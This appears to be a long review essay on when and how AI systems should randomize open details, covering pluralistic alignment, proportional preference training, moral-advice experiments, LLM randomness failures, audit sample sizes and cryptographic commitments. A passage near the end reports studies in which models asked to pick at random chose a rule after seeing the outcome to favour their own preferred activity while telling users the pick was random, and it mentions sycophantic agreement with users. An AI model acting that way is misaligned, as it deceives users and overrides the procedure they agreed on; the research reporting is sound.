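The second method gives the eye charity about $25,000 more and costs the schools nothing. Under the first method, no single recommendation was a mistake and no donor is worse off by their own standards, but the patients are. With this many donors, that loss is practically certain. It would not occur with pictures of CEOs, because no sponsor's bonus depends on them. Danan's result is therefore a reason to plan recommendations together when they share a pool of money or some other good.

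### A test for an open detail

These cases suggest a way to check whether a detail is truly open. Change that detail, leave the rest of the output alone, and ask four questions:

1. Does the new version still satisfy what the user said and the evident purpose of the request?
2. Is it still accurate about any real person, time or place that the request refers to?
3. Does the new detail fit with the others?
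4. Have the reasons for preferring either version run out, after a reasonable search, so that a small advantage would settle the matter?

An output that fails any of the first three questions is not in the acceptable set. If it fails only the fourth, the system should choose the better version. If it can't compare them, it should ask the user or settle on one and say so. This may also apply to many disputed moral questions.

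The test applies to each detail separately, since one request can contain both open and settled ones.

| Request | Detail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Draw a CEO" | Sex | Open, unless the conversation settles it |
| A slide about the CEO of a named company | Sex | Settled by fact |
| The Founding Fathers signing the Declaration | Ethnicity | Settled by fact |
| The Founding Fathers signing the Declaration | Which of the lesser-known signers stands nearest the window | Open, if no record settles it |
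| A charity for a $100 gift | Which charity | Choose on the evidence, and draw only between real ties |
| A holiday by the sea or in the mountains | Which one | Not comparable for this user, so ask or decide once |

The user's purpose can allow variation in a detail that historical accuracy would otherwise fix. The musical *Hamilton* cast mostly actors of colour as the Founding Fathers, and someone designing a poster for a similar production could reasonably want the range of faces that would be wrong for a history lesson. Both requests might say "draw the Founding Fathers", so screening based only on the prompt can't distinguish them.

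## Moral and political questions on which people disagree

When a user asks whether a city should close more streets to cars, the request is complete, unlike a request for a CEO, which leaves out a detail. But people disagree about the answer. Suppose that 50% of residents want to close many more streets, 30% want to do so with exemptions, and 20% want no change. A system could apply frequency matching to these opinions by drawing one answer with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

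Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this distributional pluralism. A model has it, relative to a population *G*, if the model is as likely as *G* to give each answer *y* to a question *x*:

*P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P<sub>G</sub>*(*y* | *x*)

They distinguish it from two other ways of handling disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas acceptable in politics, the model presents all the reasonable answers together. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a perspective that the user specifies. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), the source of the streets example, illustrates steering with a user who wants priority for people with limited mobility.

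Sorensen and colleagues value distributional pluralism mainly for modelling a population, for instance to try out a survey before paying real respondents. For advice, they suggest Overton pluralism. If a researcher asks what a randomly chosen American would say about the death penalty, an answer drawn in proportion to American opinion is accurate, but the same draw doesn't answer someone who asks whether the death penalty is wrong.

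Both alternatives need limits too. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population agree with it, so a popular falsehood could qualify unless someone rules it out. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that it is hard to determine what counts as reasonable, and for whom. With steering, a developer has to decide which perspectives to refuse, and steering by a broad label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype.

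### From comparisons to probabilities

The usual training of chatbots moves them away from distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues tested models before and after this training and compared their answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence that Zheng and colleagues used for invented characters. The distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and American answers is 0.26.

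The training method may be part of the cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the chatbot earns the highest reward by giving that answer every time. If that share fell to 49%, it would earn the highest reward by always giving the other answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which weakens this effect.

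The ideal proportional rule is to pick one person at random and give that person's favourite answer, which economists call random dictatorship. But training data usually contain only comparisons, and populations with different favourites can produce the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the largest share of people who could have each answer as their favourite. If 80% of people prefer exemptions to no change, at most 20% can have no change as their favourite. In general, the upper limit for answer *i* is its worst result against any rival, and the method sets the probabilities in proportion to these limits:

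*u<sub>i</sub>* = min<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> Pr(*i* preferred to *j*)

*π<sub>i</sub>* = *u<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *u<sub>j</sub>*

To apply this to the streets, suppose that everyone who doesn't rank exemptions first ranks them second, and that people who do rank them first prefer no change to many more closures.

| Answer | Favourite of | Upper limit | Chance under the proportional method | Chance under standard training |
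|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close many more streets | 50% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Close more, with exemptions | 30% | 50% | 42% | 100% |
| No change | 20% | 20% | 17% | 0% |

Standard training, without the penalty, selects the answer with the highest Borda score, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Exemptions average 1.3 points, against 1.0 for many more closures and 0.7 for no change. So the system would never answer "many more closures", which half the population likes best. Exemptions are nobody's last choice, so a council that had to adopt one policy might do well to adopt them. But an assistant that answers a million separate users doesn't have to settle on a single policy.

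Kim and colleagues prove that each answer's probability is at least a certain fraction of its supporters' share. The fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the limits, or 83% in this example, and a developer can calculate it from the comparisons. With only two answers, each answer's probability equals its supporters' share. With many answers, the worst case is poor, because no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee a fraction above 2/*M* for every population, where *M* is the number of answers. For 20 answers, the highest possible guarantee is a tenth. The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with 20% of the population can't raise its favourite's chance above 60%.

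One test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard training, at least one film that some people liked best had no chance of being recommended. Under the proportional method, every film's chance was at least 49% of its supporters' share on average. The proportional method's recommendations were less popular overall. People preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one 60% of the time, compared with 78% under standard training. The method has a setting that trades proportionality against popularity.

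The results for language models are weaker. For invented preferences about colours, the guaranteed fraction rose from zero to only 9%. It rose from 38% to 50% in a test of writing styles and from 13% to 14% in a test of levels of expertise, with another language model making the comparisons in place of people. None of the experiments involved a moral or political question.

### Matching opinions nobody has surveyed

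Users ask about far more issues than pollsters do, so a proportional system would often have to guess what people think. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model on the shares of Americans who gave each answer to political survey questions, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. Jo measured how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of answers to match the public's responses. Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13, while adjusting the original model's temperature reduced it only to 0.17.

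Training on one topic also improved the match on nearly every other, especially when the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. But the model trained on survey questions became less accurate on tests of general knowledge. Another model, which Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without a punchline. The base model had only a billion parameters, so larger models may have milder side effects.

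Results also depend heavily on the model. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on survey results from many countries and tested them on 1,191 new questions. The Jensen–Shannon distance ranged from 0.217 to 0.539. The model that scored 0.539 had scored 0.394 without this training, when it was just asked to answer for a given country. The researchers' own method uses no survey answers. It generates several perspectives for each demographic group and averages the answers. Its distances varied less, from 0.270 to 0.292, but were still about as large as the gap between Japan and the United States.

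A good overall match can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other in favour of a proposal. A model that reverses these figures when it answers for each group still matches the population perfectly, at 50%. They also show that a model can match the public's answers closely overall yet never give an answer that one person in ten holds.

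Flattery could produce a similar result. If a model favors the view each user has expressed, its answers across all users may match public opinion even though few users hear a view they don't share. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes such pluralism as "real in the marginal, absent in the conditional". Choosing a view at random avoids this if the odds don't depend on the user's opinion.

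Someone also has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general system such as ChatGPT should match, but leave the question open. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that better understanding would remove deep disagreements about values. They prefer many systems controlled by different communities to a single system that represents everybody. Having many systems would make the population easier to choose, though members of each community would still disagree with one another.

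### What a draw does for minority views

One argument for randomizing is that, without it, a system that always guesses the majority's taste keeps failing the same people, as does a model trained on average preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that a user in the minority on several matters, such as formality and level of detail, gets a model that suits them badly on all of them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this is unfair in itself, because the training procedure puts minorities at a disadvantage whatever they prefer.

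The argument is stronger for politics than for style. If an assistant gives a million users the same answer about the streets, the other positions may fade from public discussion even though at least half the population holds them. A proportional draw would give 200,000 of those users the case for no change. It would also prevent a tiny shift in opinion from reversing the answer everyone gets.

But Overton pluralism would show all million users the case for no change. If the main concern is keeping minority views visible, it is better than a lottery whenever the answer has room for several positions. People who hold a minority view also have no obvious claim, in Broome's sense, to have an assistant endorse it to strangers. They could more plausibly complain that the assistant omits or misrepresents their view, and presenting the range of views meets that complaint without a lottery.

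Random choice is more clearly useful when the output has room for only one view. A novelist who asks for a minor character with an opinion on car-free streets needs one opinion, and nobody would mistake it for the system's advice. A writer who asks for hundreds of such characters may want their opinions to match the real mix of views in the town.

### An experiment with contradictory advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in several wordings in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed one of the six to each participant in an online experiment.

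Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor. The two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three wordings made 24 conditions. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed responses from the 767 who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

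The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas, and naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. A follow-up by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people and removed the supporting argument from some of the answers.

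| Bridge experiment | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought so after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| First study, human advisor | 72% | 17% |
| First study, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT without an argument | 77% | 23% |

Advice without reasons swayed people as much as advice with reasons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a dilemma. This is a reason to doubt that users will discount a randomly drawn opinion if its argument is weak.

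The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The analysis left out everyone who hadn't taken in the advice, 59% of the first sample, and neither study had a group that received no advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared 1,814 people in Japan who received advice with 111 who didn't. Advice changed judgments in the switch version but had no detectable effect in the bridge version, where the American effect had been large.

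These experiments count against giving everyone the same answer at least as much as against choosing one at random. On the first study's figures for ChatGPT, 63% of users would favour pushing if all were told to push, 25% if all were told not to, and 44% if half were told each. Choosing at random would therefore preserve more disagreement than either fixed answer. But it is a strange way to preserve it, because many people's views would depend on which answer they happened to get rather than on their own thinking.

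### What later models do

By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT's responses identified the trolley problem and no longer took a side, but its answers still varied when it was forced to choose. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024 and asked for a yes or a no. On the switch version, GPT-4o's answers were yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and most of the rest avoided a clear answer. Pfeffer and colleagues note that this resembles the split in surveys of people. The newer o1-mini, which reasons before answering, answered yes 99.2% of the time. Greater consistency replaced something close to distributional pluralism with a fixed default on a question that still divides people.

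Everyday dilemmas are a better test, because developers can't train a model to recognize all of them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the researchers repeated a question unchanged, 4% to 13% of verdicts differed, depending on the model. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, especially where nobody seemed to be at fault.

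Newer models have replaced these four, but the pattern is another reason not to treat a model's inconsistency as a random draw. Someone may get a different verdict on the same story only because they wrote "she" instead of "I".

### Popularity and conflicting advice

Even a properly designed random draw needs a reason to weight answers by their popularity. Some contested questions are partly factual, and many people can be wrong about the facts. Wu and colleagues mention vaccination, where attitudes vary even when the medical evidence is clear. A system that matched those attitudes would deliberately give some users bad medical advice. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that common but harmful opinions would come up often, and suggest drawing only from reasonable views. This helps, but someone then has to decide which views are reasonable, which was the main difficulty with Overton pluralism.

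If a view's popularity is some evidence that it is right, a system should give the most popular answer every time, because picking answers in proportion to their popularity is a poor way to guess. If popularity is no evidence, it gives a user who wants to know what to do no reason to accept the result. Picking in proportion to popularity makes sense as a way to share influence among the people who hold the views, but a user with a moral problem hasn't asked for that.

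Drawing answers at random also gives conflicting advice to people in the same position. Suppose two sisters separately ask whether it would be wrong to move their father into a care home against his wishes. Both face the same odds of each answer, so the draw satisfies individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues define it. If the odds are even, half the time one sister will hear that it would be wrong and the other that it wouldn't. A difference like this harms nobody when the outputs are pictures of CEOs, but the sisters have to make one decision together, and each may now believe that the system has judged in her favour.

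The same problem can arise within one conversation. If a user asks two closely related moral questions and the system draws each answer separately at even odds, half of users will get two answers that don't fit together. Current models already contradict themselves even without deliberate randomization. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to reason within a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, about variations on one scenario. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs they compared, although the rate was negligible in other cases. Some of the differences may have been justified, since the variations changed the moral problem slightly.

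A developer could avoid such contradictions by randomly selecting one complete outlook for each user and keeping to it. Each user would get coherent advice, and the distribution of outlooks across users could still match the population's. But a single random selection would determine whether someone spent years getting advice based on utilitarianism or on absolute duties. Letting users specify a perspective would make the advice equally coherent, and they would know which perspective it reflected.

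## Whether the draw is random and what it can hide

The arguments for random draws assume that the system really makes a draw, with the odds its designer intended. A language model that is simply told to pick at random often does neither. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe a spoken final exam that an AI agent gave at New York University. The agent's instructions listed eight case studies and told it to select one at random. In the first six days, it chose the case about Zillow's home-buying programme in 6 of 7 exams. With fair draws, the chance that any of the eight cases would come up at least 6 times in 7 exams is about 1 in 5,200.

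Ipeirotis and Rizakos then took the Zillow case off the list. The agent switched to a predictive policing case and chose it in 14 of the next 22 exams, though equal odds would have produced about three. Students who noticed the pattern could have prepared the likely case or tipped off their classmates. For the next group of students, a short program drew the case and passed it to the agent. All eight cases came up over 37 exams, and the most common one came up eight times, about what a fair draw would produce.

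### Knowing the odds without following them

The exam agent's failure is typical. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked several models for a number from 0 to 9, with every number equally likely, and repeated the request 1,024 times in separate conversations. The models' written reasoning showed a correct understanding of equal odds, but their answers were nowhere near uniform, and numbers such as 7 came up far too often. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, Qwen3 answered 42 every time.

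The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". When the list began with "up, down" instead, they favoured "left" and "right", which had moved to the middle.

The failure occurs partly because a language model randomly selects tokens rather than options. To pick a digit fairly without reasoning first, the model would have to give all ten digits the same probability. Gu and colleagues found that one version of OLMo 3, trained to reason, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Before that training, the base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%, so the training seems to cause much of the problem.

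Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, brought the answers closer to uniform, but they still failed the statistical tests. At very high temperatures the models also began to break the required answer format. A model that reasons before it answers may settle on an option partway through, and after that the temperature has little effect on which option it gives.

An attacker can exploit such habits. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. If the guard follows those odds, an attack on any server succeeds 75% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who had noticed and targeted it would have succeeded 99.9% of the time.

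*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 kinds of distribution, from a weighted coin to a bell curve, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed every test and the other passed one. The models did somewhat better when they produced all 1,000 numbers in a single answer, because they could compensate for earlier numbers. This doesn't help an assistant that picks one charity for each user, because the users are in separate conversations.

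Zhao and colleagues also tried a task much closer to drawing a CEO. They asked six models to write image prompts describing a person in a coat, and gave them target shares for sex and ethnicity based on US census figures. In GPT-4o's prompts, 75% of the people were men, against a target of 49.5%, and none were Hispanic, against a target of 20%. In Llama 4 Scout's, 97% were women. An operator therefore can't get a target distribution just by writing it into the instructions.

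General ability does not seem to solve the problem. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 tasks, including shuffling short lists and simulating random programs. A model passed a task if, by a lenient test, 100 of its outputs could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under 5%, both lower than a Qwen model with two billion parameters. These results were without extended reasoning, which raised the scores somewhat.

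### Taking the random number from outside

Models randomize much better when something else supplies the random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded down to 4, and took the colour four places after the first, which was purple. Each colour gets a seventh of the range between 0 and 1, so the result is as random as the number supplied. When the task was to pick one of ten digits, every Qwen3 model with at least four billion parameters passed the test. The method also worked for unequal odds. The bias returned when a model was asked to invent the starting number, because it favoured certain numbers.

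A model can instead write and run code to make the draw, but this can fail in a way that is easy to miss. The Gemini models wrote ordinary Python to draw a number, but the environment that ran the code seems to have started from the same seed each time, so separate requests kept getting the same result. Telling the models to take a seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Requests made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a random number tool that keeps its state between requests.

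Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked models to simulate coins with 101 different probabilities of landing on 1, from 0% to 100%, flipping each coin 100 times. Llama 3.1 missed the requested share of 1s by about 20 percentage points on average, while coins with exactly those probabilities would have missed by about three by chance. The researchers then had a program flip a fair coin and the model decide whether to accept each result. To get 1 with a probability of 80%, for example, the model should accept every 1 but only a quarter of the 0s, with a new flip after each rejection. This reduced the average miss to six points.

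For a 50/50 choice, the program's first flip already gives the right odds, and the model can only make them worse. Letting a program make the whole draw, as one did for the exam, is simpler.

### Preferences behind a random pick

An outside random number is not enough if the model still decides what the number means. Betley and colleagues showed this using the example of the friends who could not agree on plans in Los Angeles. The researchers first had each model rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they gave the model 10,000 pairs of activities and asked it to pick one from each pair completely at random, ignoring any preferences. They then measured the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. A correlation of 0 would mean the ratings made no difference, while 1 would mean the picks rose exactly in line with them. The table shows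 the results for GPT-5.5.

| Help available to GPT-5.5 | Correlation between ratings and picks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| A clock showing millionths of a second | 0.53 |
| A fair coin flip | 0.14 |

GPT-5.5 could have used the clock to choose at random by deciding in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity, but it often chose the rule after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did the same. It had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. When the clock showed an even number, it took even to mean the first activity, which was Mount Baldy. When that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule that selected Mount Baldy again. The models had less room to do this with a coin, probably because heads for the first option is such an obvious rule.

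The friends would have had little chance of noticing. Betley and colleagues found that the model's answers mostly presented the pick as random, even when a summary of its reasoning showed it deliberately choosing its preferred activity. In some of its reasoning, the model acknowledged that a language model can't be perfectly random but said it would try. Even if the friends had read this warning, it would have misled them, because it suggests that the errors don't favor any particular activity.

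More reasoning generally reduced the bias, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed none at their highest reasoning setting. The models may also have been trying to help by picking what they thought would be best for the friends. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking for separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user. The models' own preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out the other explanation. Either way, the friends had agreed to let chance decide, and the model decided for them while appearing to follow their instructions.

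The preference would matter more if it were for one kind of person. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between two groups or two statements when nothing in the question supported either. Some of the models' responses described the choice as random. A random choice would give the same answer about half the time after the order of the options was swapped. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer 82% of the time in a test based on stereotypes.

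Marcuzzi and colleagues found these claims of randomness by searching for keywords. They admit this method is fragile, so they also told the models to answer at random. One test presented a toxic sentence and asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have said it. Llama 3.1 70B picked the man about 98% of the time under ordinary instructions and 96% when told to answer randomly. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure fell from about 93% to 58%. The researchers conclude that most models respond "anything but randomly". That is true of Llama, but the instruction removed most of the bias in some of the other models.

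### How many outputs an audit needs

Even when a draw is random, a single result gives almost no information about the odds. Detecting a bias requires repeated draws, and the number needed rises steeply as the bias gets smaller.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a system gives two options equal odds. A common standard is a test that wrongly accuses a fair system 5% of the time (the significance level) and catches a biased one 80% of the time (the power). If the fair probability is *p*<sub>0</sub> and the biased one is *p*<sub>1</sub>, the number of independent draws required is approximately

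*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]²

It takes about 194 draws to tell a 60/40 split from a 50/50 split. The numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39, which is divided by 0.1 and then squared.

| Actual odds | Draws needed to tell them from 50/50 |
|---|---|
| 80/20 | 20 |
| 70/30 | 47 |
| 60/40 | 194 |
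| 55/45 | 783 |
| 51/49 | about 19,600 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many samples. The exam agent's habit was so strong that a few days of exams revealed it, but an auditor could easily miss a 60/40 bias in a class of 37 students. Bias involving small groups is even harder to detect. If a generator depicted Pacific Islanders in proportion to their share of US residents, an auditor would need nearly 1,600 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. An auditor who tests 100 jobs separately at the 5% level should also expect to wrongly find bias in about five of them, even if the system is fair for all 100.

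Users could pool their results, but people are more likely to share surprising pictures than ordinary ones. Complaints are also a weak form of audit because people who check only their own cases won't reliably expose departures from the rules when those departures favour them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) make this point about automated decisions by governments and companies in *Accountable Algorithms*.

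Even an auditor who collects enough outputs has tested only one configuration of the system. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, studied three diffusion language models, which start with a blank passage and can fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. They measured how often the models followed stereotypes under 24 combinations of settings, such as how many tokens to fill in at each step. Each model's bias score changed by more than 40% across the settings, and the order of the three models from least to most biased also changed.

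Extra training lowered the bias on average, but it did not reliably make the models less sensitive to the settings. An operator who switched to a faster setting at busy times could therefore change the odds without changing the model. The auditor should test with the settings that users get, and retest when the operator changes them.

### The right shares with unequal portrayals

Counting men and women can also miss differences in how well a system portrays them. An image generator might show equal numbers of male and female CEOs, but vary the men's ages, faces and offices while making the women look nearly identical. Drawing each CEO's sex at random would hide this problem, because the totals would be roughly equal.

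Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that a model can produce every group in the correct share and still have a larger error for one group than for the others. They measure error as the distance between the distribution of a model's outputs and the distribution it is supposed to reproduce. For any overall error, and any gap smaller than that error, a model can match every group's share while its error for one group exceeds its error for all the others by at least that gap. In their simplest example, two groups are equally common and the overall error is 1, but the error is 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

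The proof shows only that such models are possible, so Vérine and colleagues also tested real ones. They generated faces and short biographies, discarding surplus outputs until men and women appeared in the target shares. For each sex, they then measured precision, the share of outputs that resemble real examples, and recall, the share of the real variety that the outputs cover. For faces, the gaps between men and women reached 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall. For biographies, which came from small language models, they reached 25.4 and 15.1. In most cases, the outputs for women had higher precision and lower recall, so they were more realistic but less varied than those for men.

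They propose a standard called equalized generative treatment. For any two groups *a* and *b*, it requires

|*D*(*P<sub>a</sub>*, *Q<sub>a</sub>*) − *D*(*P<sub>b</sub>*, *Q<sub>b</sub>*)| ≤ *δ*

where *P<sub>a</sub>* is the target distribution for group *a*, *Q<sub>a</sub>* is the distribution of the model's outputs for that group, *D* is the distance between them, and *δ* is the largest acceptable gap. This resembles the requirement that Ohayon and colleagues proposed for restored faces.

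A model could meet this standard by portraying every group equally badly. Vérine and colleagues recommend a training method meant to avoid this by reducing the error for whichever group currently has the highest error. In one image generator, it cut the gap between men and women from 2.2 points to 0.3 on a measure that adds precision and recall. But recall for the group that had been doing better fell from 91.7% to 86.6%. For biographies, the largest gap on the same measure fell only from 40 points to 35.

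The standard also takes the target distribution as given. If the real biographies describe women's careers in stereotyped terms, a model that copies them perfectly has zero error. An auditor who cares about stereotypes has to look at the portrayals themselves.

### Odds that users never see

A draw can also make an unfair choice of odds look neutral. If a company says only that its system picks CEOs at random, users can't tell whether the odds come from workforce statistics, the population, or whatever the model learned in training. The operator of a system that recommends charities could give a commercial partner a 70% chance and still truthfully call every recommendation random.

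Publishing the odds would expose this. The operator would also need to explain why it chose those probabilities and list the options, since an omitted option has no chance of being drawn. Users could then dispute the choice without making hundreds of requests to discover it. But publishing a rule doesn't prove that the operator follows it. Kroll and colleagues note that someone selected for a tax audit or an airport search may wonder whether the rule really selected them or "some bureaucrat singled me out on a whim".

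### Making a draw that outsiders can check

Kroll and colleagues want a system to prove that it applied the same announced rules in every case, a property they call procedural regularity. One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. The owner of a file computes a short code from it and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the file from the code, but when the owner later reveals the file and a matching key, anyone can confirm that the file hasn't changed.

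The friends could use a commitment to settle their evening without having to trust the assistant:

1. They agree that an even total means the film and an odd total means bowling.
2. The assistant's software selects 0 or 1 and sends the friends a commitment to that number.
3. One of the friends tosses a coin and announces 0 or 1.
4. The software reveals its number and the key, and everyone adds the two numbers.

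The total is equally likely to be even or odd if at least one of the numbers comes from a fair toss and the other doesn't depend on it. So a fair toss by the friends protects them even if the software always selects 1. The commitment stops the software from changing its number after hearing the friends' number, and hides the software's number until they have answered. The commitment has to include a long random string, because otherwise anyone could compute the codes for 0 and 1 and see which one matched. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) uses the same order of steps to collect statistics privately. Each participant commits to a share of the randomness before seeing the server's share.

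Commitments don't stop someone from refusing to reveal the number, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. If a refusal led to a new draw, an operator who wanted the film to win could refuse once whenever bowling won, raising the film's chance from 50% to 75%. The friends should agree in advance that they get to choose if the operator refuses.

Kroll and colleagues apply their tools to a much larger draw, the US State Department's diversity visa lottery. Applicants can't watch this lottery take place, and the department can't let them check it by publishing everyone's personal details. A checkable version could work like this:

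1. The department closes applications and publishes the rules, including how the odds are set. It also publishes commitments to the selection software, the list of applicants and a secret random number.
2. On a date announced in advance, an event outside the department's control, such as a televised lottery, produces a second number.
3. The software combines the two numbers and uses the result to select the winners.
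4. The department proves that the winners came from the software, list and secret number to which it had committed.

The draw needs the second number, from the televised lottery, because a commitment only prevents the department from changing its secret number later. Without the lottery number, an official could try many secret numbers beforehand and commit to one that selects a friend. If the friend has a 1% chance in a fair draw, trying 460 numbers would give the official a 99% chance of finding one that wins. With the lottery number included, the official can't do this without knowing the lottery result in advance. The secret number protects the draw against someone who rigs the televised lottery.

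The last step can use a zero-knowledge proof, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes as revealing nothing except that a statement is true. Here the statement would be that the committed software, run on the committed list with the combined number, selects these winners. The proof wouldn't show that the list was complete, so each applicant would also need a way to confirm that they were on it.

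These protocols can have flaws. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) examines one that Kroll designed to hold an authority accountable. The original analysis considered only misconduct by the authority, but later work found that any person subject to a decision could falsely accuse the authority. The revised protocol adds digital signatures so that each side can prove which messages it sent.

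An AI company could apply the same idea without proving anything about its language model, because only the small program that makes the draw needs checking. Each morning the company could commit to a secret number, then combine it with a fresh number from the user's device for every request. At the end of the day it could publish the results of the draws without the users' messages. An auditor could then count thousands of real draws instead of sending 200 test requests.

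The auditor would still have to compare the draws with the outputs. If the program selects a woman in her sixties and the image generator makes her look thirty, the proof of the draw is still valid even though the picture is wrong. Kroll and colleagues also stress that following a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule. A company could prove that it gave two equally qualified applicants chances of 90% and 10%, and the draw would still be unfair.

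For pictures of invented CEOs, published odds and a regular audit are probably enough, because users have little reason to suspect that someone fixed a particular picture. The extra work of a commitment is easier to justify when a draw decides who gets a job interview, because the commitment lets a rejected applicant check that nobody picked the winner and then called it chance.

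## Asking the user, showing several outputs, or leaving the detail out

Unlike a doctor who has one kidney to give and two patients with equal claims to it, an AI system can often avoid the choice. It could ask which kind of CEO the user wants, show two versions, or word the answer so that the detail never comes up. If any of these works, the system doesn't need to randomize. But they all have drawbacks, and sometimes they only move the random choice to another step.

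### A model of when to ask

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice between asking and guessing. A request leaves *n* details open, and each detail has two possible values. Users fall into two clusters with opposite tastes. In one of the paper's examples, some visitors to a city prefer museums and historical sites, while others prefer restaurants and cafés. Each user departs from the cluster's usual taste on any given detail with a probability *p*, which is below one half. The system knows how common each taste is but not which cluster a user belongs to. It asks about *k* details and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

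*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

where *B* is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs the user as much as a wrong guess.

Asking about one detail helps mainly because the answer helps predict the others. A traveller who picks a museum over a café has probably revealed a good deal about what they want from the rest of the trip. If tastes within a cluster vary a lot, the answer reveals little and the system should guess instead. Guessing can also be better when one cluster is much larger than the others. With 90% of users in one cluster and only three or six open details, asking nothing gives the best average whatever *p* is, so the minority keeps getting what the majority likes.

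To give more weight to users who are badly served, Park and colleagues measure welfare as

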